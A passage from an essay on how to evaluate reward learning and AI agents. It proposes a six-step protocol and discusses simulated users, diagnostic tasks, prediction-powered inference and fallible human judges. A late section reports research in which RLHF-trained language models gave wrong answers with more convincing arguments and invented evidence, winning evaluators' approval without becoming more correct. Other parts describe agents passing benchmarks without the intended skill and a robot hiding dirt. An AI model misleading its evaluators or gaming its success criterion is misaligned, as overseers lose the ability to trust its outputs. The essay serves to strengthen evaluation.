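One of the faults, which made the simulator stop too early, also made it look more realistic by some measures. Without this fault, the simulator tended to write more messages than real users, so stopping early brought the length of its conversations closer to theirs. A simulator can therefore match people's average behaviour because of a fault.

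Most of these comparisons also rely on participants playing a role. *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (Veyret, Brabant and colleagues, 2026) instead used real support conversations from a telecommunications company. A classifier distinguished conversations written by GPT-4o mini from real ones every time, and those written by a small model trained on the company's data with 97.7% accuracy. Yet volunteers found the small model's conversations about as realistic as real ones. The researchers didn't test whether the differences the classifier detected would change an agent's success rate.

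## Evaluation protocols that would reveal an unclear success criterion

A few extra checks would have exposed most of the problems in these experiments on games, robots, chatbots and customer-service agents. The table combines them into a six-step protocol. Recent papers use some of the steps, but none of those described below uses all of them.

| Step | Problem it detects | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
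| State the success criterion before the run | Researchers choose a criterion that suits their results | A few hours |
| Add a trivial-reward baseline | The task can be passed without the feedback | One more set of training runs |
| Cross several simulated teachers with several learners | A method wins only because it shares the teacher's assumptions | Several times the computing |
| Keep judges separate from teachers | The system has learned its teachers' blind spots | Recruiting more people |
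| Record ties, refusals and disagreement | An average hides conflicting ideas of success | Little to record, more to measure well |
| Score by more than one criterion | The winner depends on the criterion | Little for existing data, a lot for informed approval |

### Writing the criterion down first

A useful criterion states whose approval counts and what those people will know when they give it. For the cleaning robot, the criterion might be that at least 80% of owners still approve of the robot's work after lifting the rug and inspecting the floor. A program that counts dirt in the dustbin can't check this, so the researchers would find out before training that they needed another way to score the robot.

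Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that researchers should publicly register their plans before running experiments with AI agents, as many psychologists already do for their own studies. Rerunning an experiment with a language model takes seconds and costs pennies, so researchers can easily keep changing the set-up until they get the result they expected. Vaccaro demonstrated the danger with a test of anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to influence an estimate. Across 2,430 combinations of models, prompts and other choices, the results ranged from strong human-like anchoring to strong anchoring in the opposite direction.

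Under Vaccaro's template, researchers register the main outcome, the statistical test, the decision rule, and the treatment of refusals. If a language model scores the answers, they also register its prompt and how they will handle disagreement between evaluators. They must also disclose pilot tests, so someone who tried fifteen prompts for a simulated customer would have to report that. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI evaluations, adds the performance researchers expect relative to a baseline.

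*Located but Not Releasable* (2026) shows how strict preregistration can be. Before collecting data, its researchers archived their thresholds, test sets, random seeds and the exact wording of each possible conclusion. All three registered tests in the first stage failed, and the paper reports each failure.

However, registering a criterion doesn't make it a good one. Researchers could register the dustbin count, follow their plan perfectly and still train a robot that ruins the floor.

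### Trivial baselines and crossed simulators

On many offline control benchmarks, agents trained with a constant reward do well, so Shin and colleagues recommend checking for this before using a benchmark to compare learned rewards. The equivalent check for a customer-service benchmark is to test an agent that does nothing. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that returned only empty responses on the airline tasks in τ-bench. It passed 38% of the tasks, compared with 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o. The do-nothing agent passed tasks where the right response was to refuse a request, such as a request to change a non-refundable ticket.

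Zhu and colleagues turned such problems into a checklist and applied it to ten popular agent benchmarks. Seven had flaws in how they judged success, and seven had tasks that an agent could pass without the intended skill or fail despite having it. A do-nothing agent takes only minutes to build, so there is little reason to omit it from an evaluation.

Crossing teachers with learners takes more computing. Suppose that one simulated teacher chooses clips by summed reward and another by regret, and that researchers test two learners with each. These scores are invented:

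| | Summed-reward teacher | Regret teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Learner that assumes summed reward | 90 | 60 |
| Learner that assumes regret | 70 | 85 |

Each learner outperforms the other two when the teacher matches its assumption. A benchmark with only the first teacher would favour the learner in the top row. Testing three learners with three teachers, with five runs of each combination on each of eight tasks, takes 360 training runs, compared with 120 for a single teacher.

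Researchers still need human answers to find out which teacher is more realistic, but they don't need to train any agents. They can check which preference model better predicts those answers, as in the delivery game. The average penalty used there depends on how much randomness each model assumes, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also counted how many choices each model predicted correctly with the randomness removed.

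*PEARL* (2026), which trains AI tutors, applies part of this idea to conversation. It tested its tutor with three different simulated students, and the tutor scored 11.0 to 14.9 points higher than the untrained version with all of them. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on one simulator's habits, though it might depend on habits that all three share.

### Separate judges, ties and disagreement

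When the same people teach a system and judge it, their blind spots affect both the training and the evaluation. New judges help, especially if they don't know which method produced the behaviour. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, 2026) trained a real robot arm with several learned rewards and tested each resulting policy in 20 blind trials, in random order and from matched starting positions.

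Judges should also give their verdicts before they see anyone else's. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), 300 people saw an AI judge's verdicts and reasoning before being asked whether they agreed. A majority agreed in every case, but the paper acknowledges that the explanations probably influenced them. It also includes a separate human study. In the *PEARL* experiments, two experienced teachers independently compared 300 pairs of tutoring dialogues before resolving their disagreements. *PEARL* reports how well reward models matched the teachers on close pairs and on clear-cut pairs separately, since a high average could come entirely from the easy ones.

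Storing a tie or a refusal requires no extra judgments, but measuring disagreement requires at least two judges per item, which most pairs of Minecraft recordings probably didn't have. In the τ-bench study with human customers, Zhou and colleagues used three separate groups of people. They could measure how much the groups differed overall, but three people per task are too few to show much about agreement on any particular task.

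### Rankings that change with the criterion

Mirenzi (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, reports two criteria that lead to different conclusions. 101 people chose examples to teach a learner a reward, sharing the job with a simulated teacher, so the learner's knowledge could change without the person seeing why. Mirenzi tested statements in which the learner corrected the person's beliefs about what it knew. With these statements, the learned reward was closer to the true one than with no statements or with simpler ones that gave the learner's mean estimate. But when Mirenzi measured how much people reduced regret in their own rounds of teaching, the new statements were better than no statements but not better than the simpler ones. Reporting only one of these measures would have given a simpler and less accurate account of the method.

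Thiruvenkadam and colleagues also compared two ways of judging a reward model. They had people score 250 recorded attempts at five tasks, then measured how well each reward model ranked the attempts and detected successes. They also used some of the reward models to train the robot. A reward model's results on the recordings only loosely predicted how well the robot learned with it. For example, on a failed attempt at a pouring task, a reward model trained partly on simulated failures made predictions close to those of the original model. But the robot succeeded at pouring 60% of the time when trained with the new model, and 35% with the original. With 20 trials each, this difference could be due to chance.

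Researchers who have already collected the data can report several criteria with little extra work. A paper comparing four methods has six pairs, and it could list the pairs whose order changes from one criterion to another, with the uncertainty for each.

### Tasks that separate two readings of the feedback

Feedback can be consistent with two different goals. On an ordinary benchmark, both goals may lead to the same behaviour, so a high score doesn't show which one the system learned. A diagnostic task is a small task built so that the two goals lead to different behaviour. DERAIL, which Freire and colleagues released in 2020, contains nine kinds of diagnostic task. Freire and colleagues compare these tasks to unit tests in programming, which check one part of a program at a time.

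The InitShift task has a starting point with two branches and two endpoints on each branch. From left to right, the endpoints are worth 1, −1, −1 and 2. An expert demonstrates the task by going right twice and collecting 2. The learner then has to start on the left branch, where left earns 1 and right earns −1. The demonstrations could be read as "go right" or "go to that endpoint". Only the first reading tells the learner what to do from its new position, and following it earns −1. Methods that learned from demonstrations to reward particular actions did worse than random choice. The 2017 preference-learning method succeeded because it could compare clips from the learner's own starting point.

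RiskyPath tests how a learner interprets outcomes decided by chance. The safe route reaches the goal in two steps. A shortcut is equally likely to lead to the goal, worth 1, or a trap, worth −100. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an older method for inferring rewards from demonstrations, assumes that a demonstrator can largely control the outcome. It did poorly on this task, while a later version that handles chance correctly did well.

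A pair of tasks called EarlyTerm checks for a bias towards ending or prolonging episodes. Every step earns 1 in one task and −1 in the other, so the agent should continue in the first and stop in the second. Freire and colleagues tested three implementations of the same imitation algorithm, GAIL. Two matched the expert when continuing was right and did worse than random when stopping was right. The third did the reverse. If they had used only one of the tasks, a biased implementation could have scored perfectly.

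The preference-learning program did as well as the expert in some EarlyTerm runs and no better than random in others. Its clips were equally long and all had the same total reward, so the random initialisation of its reward model determined whether it continued or stopped. Averaging the runs could make these results look like partial learning.

DERAIL generates its comparisons from the benchmark reward and its demonstrations from an optimal expert. It can therefore show when an algorithm learns incorrectly from correct feedback, but not when the benchmark reward differs from what people want.

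Later theoretical work explains why such tests need more than one environment. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that a reward learned from behaviour can be too ambiguous to guarantee good results once the effects of actions or the discount factor change. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that the ambiguity can remain even after unlimited perfect feedback if the environment never reveals some of the differences that matter. In one example, a reward taught in one environment could fail in a second, while a reward taught in the second worked in both.

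The same design could test feedback from people. Suppose the owner of the cleaning robot gives feedback in a room without a rug and prefers clips that end with less visible dirt. The robot might learn to remove dirt or to hide it from the camera, and in that room it would put the dirt in the dustbin either way. The researchers then put the robot in a room with a rug close by and a dustbin far away. If it sweeps the dirt under the rug, it has learned the wrong goal, and the owner can confirm this by lifting the rug. However, researchers can only design a diagnostic task like this for a misunderstanding that someone has already imagined.

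### Correcting a simulation with a small human sample

Prediction-powered inference combines many simulated trials with a few human ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have many machine predictions and a few real measurements. Here a prediction $f$ is the score of a simulated trial, and a measurement $Y$ is the score of a human trial on the same task. With $N$ simulated trials and a further $n$ tasks that have both kinds of trial, the corrected average is

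$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (f_i - Y_i)$$

This is the simulated average minus the average amount by which simulation overstates the human score. Its 95% confidence interval is

$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

where $\sigma_{f-Y}$ is the standard deviation of the gap between the two scores and $\sigma_f$ is that of the simulated scores. If $N$ is very large, almost all the uncertainty comes from the gap.

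In this invented example, researchers compare two customer-service agents in a very large number of simulated trials and in 150 human trials each:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated success rate | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Average overstatement | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Corrected success rate | 0.68 | 0.71 |

The correction reverses the ranking, but if the gap has a standard deviation of 0.5 for each agent, each corrected rate has a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{150} \approx 0.041$, and the difference between them has a standard error of $\sqrt{2} \times 0.041 \approx 0.058$. B's lead is therefore 0.03 ± 0.11, so the reversal isn't established. Even A's simulated lead of 0.06 is compatible with the human data.

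For a lead of 0.03 to be twice its standard error, the researchers would need about 2,200 human trials per agent:

$$n = 2 \times 0.5^2 \times \left(\frac{2}{0.03}\right)^2 \approx 2{,}200$$

Even then, if B's true lead is 0.03, only about half of such experiments would show a statistically significant difference. Raising that share to 80% would take about 4,400 trials per agent, about nine times the total in the τ-bench study with human customers.

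The simulation doesn't help in this example. If each trial ends in success or failure, a standard deviation of 0.5 means that the simulated and human results differ on about a quarter of tasks. With so much disagreement, the researchers would do better to ignore the simulation and compare the human success rates directly, which would take about 1,900 trials per agent instead of 2,200. *PPI++* (2023) improves on both options by choosing how much weight to give the simulation:

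$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\bar f_{\text{all}} - \bar f_{\text{paired}})$$

Here $\bar Y$ is the human average, $\bar f_{\text{all}}$ is the average over the large set of simulated trials, and $\bar f_{\text{paired}}$ is the simulated average on the tasks people also did. Setting the weight $\lambda$ to 0 ignores the simulation, and setting it to 1 applies the full correction. The best weight in the example is about 0.4, which reduces the requirement to roughly 1,600 trials per agent.

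Savings on real robots have been similarly modest. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, paired real trials with simulations of the same objects and starting positions, which cut the number of real trials needed for similar precision by 20 to 25%. They also describe a case where the simulation was too inaccurate to help. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same approach for delicate robot-arm tasks.

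The correction is valid only if the tasks with human trials are a random sample of all the tasks, not just the easy ones. The predictions must also be independent of the data used to correct them, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) emphasises. If researchers adjust a simulated customer until it matches the 150 human trials, those trials no longer show how wrong it is on other tasks.

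Prediction-powered inference also corrects only the final score. If a simulated teacher trained agent A, the corrected rate estimates how well that agent serves people, but not how well it would have served them if humans had trained it.

### Cost, speed and repeatability

The main objection to the full protocol is cost. Each comparison in the 2022 Minecraft competition cost nearly $5. At that price, the 4,400 human trials needed for the two customer-service agents would cost about $22,000, and long conversations would probably cost more. According to *SimulatorArena* (2025), which covers maths tutoring and document writing, testing with simulated users costs less than 3% as much as testing with people.

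Waiting for people also slows development. A team that changes its agent ten times a day can't recruit new judges for every version, so it makes sense to use simulation for daily work and people for the final comparison, as proposed for the Minecraft tasks. The risk depends on how closely simulated and human judgements agree. In the *SimulatorArena* experiments, giving simulated users profiles based on real people's knowledge and writing style raised the rank correlation with human judgements from 0.61 to 0.77. A simulator like that can probably identify a poor version, but probably can't predict which of two similar versions people would prefer.

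Human results are also harder to repeat, because another laboratory will recruit different people. Publishing the recordings and individual answers lets others check the analysis, and collecting several batches shows how much the results vary.

A laboratory with no budget for human participants can still state its criterion, run a trivial baseline, report ties and use diagnostic tasks. These steps can't show whether people would approve of the result, but they can prevent some unjustified claims. Crossing simulators is affordable for small control tasks but expensive for large language models. Separate judges and informed approval always cost money, so they are most worthwhile when a paper claims that a system does what people want.

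### Judges who approve wrong answers

People can also be wrong about whether a system succeeded. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish the reward used in training, the approval of human evaluators, and actual correctness. They trained language models to answer questions about long passages and to write short programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer against the passage, or ten minutes to judge and test each program. They earned more money for correct judgements.

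| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained for this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed. Evaluators worked at least as hard on the trained models' outputs, but the wrong answers had more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. The wrong programs were harder to read and more often passed the evaluators' own tests.

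The programming model learned from a simulated teacher instead of human feedback. The teacher approved any program that passed the two simplest tests for the problem. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on simple tests. The rule's correlation with evaluators' judgements was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between evaluators. A simulated teacher that closely resembles people can therefore train a system to exploit the weaknesses it shares with them.

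Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems with the training (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The software had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of questions were impossible to answer from the text, and the reward models didn't see the passages at all. The language model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly and could improve its reward only by sounding convincing. Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment for the general reward model with full passages, a newer language model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

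They didn't repeat the human evaluations. Their critique weakens the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading, but it doesn't account for the evaluators' mistakes. People who had the full passage still approved about two thirds of the trained models' wrong answers.

These errors can change a comparison because they don't affect every system equally. Suppose two chatbots are each right half the time, and judges approve 75% of the right answers from both. If the judges also approve 41% of the first chatbot's wrong answers and 65% of the second's, the overall approval rates are 58% and 70%. The second chatbot looks better only because its wrong answers are more convincing. Using more judges of the same kind would measure this misleading difference more precisely, and prediction-powered inference would correct the simulation towards it.

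One safeguard is to include some tasks with known answers and measure how often judges approve mistakes, with a separate rate for each system rather than one for all. These tasks need to be as hard as the rest, since *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that evaluators relied more on surface cues as tasks became denser.

Experience with a system doesn't necessarily make people better judges of it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five reasoning questions with a chatbot. Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation learned how far to trust it. A chatbot that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong, 21%. When participants didn't see the correct answers, the reliable chatbot persuaded them 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%.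 Judges may therefore need practice tasks with feedback before the evaluation begins.

If nobody knows the right answers, judges could hear arguments for both sides. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of an AI model. It didn't improve after a conversation with a single AI adviser, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others.

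The gain from debate is encouraging, but random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Based on the percentages, about 92 people seem to have judged the debates, which is too few to be confident that the final accuracy was better than chance. Groups that combined their votes, weighted by confidence, did better, at 65.3%. Most language models acting as judges gained less from debate than people did, and one became less accurate, so replacing the human judges with models would probably lose much of the benefit.
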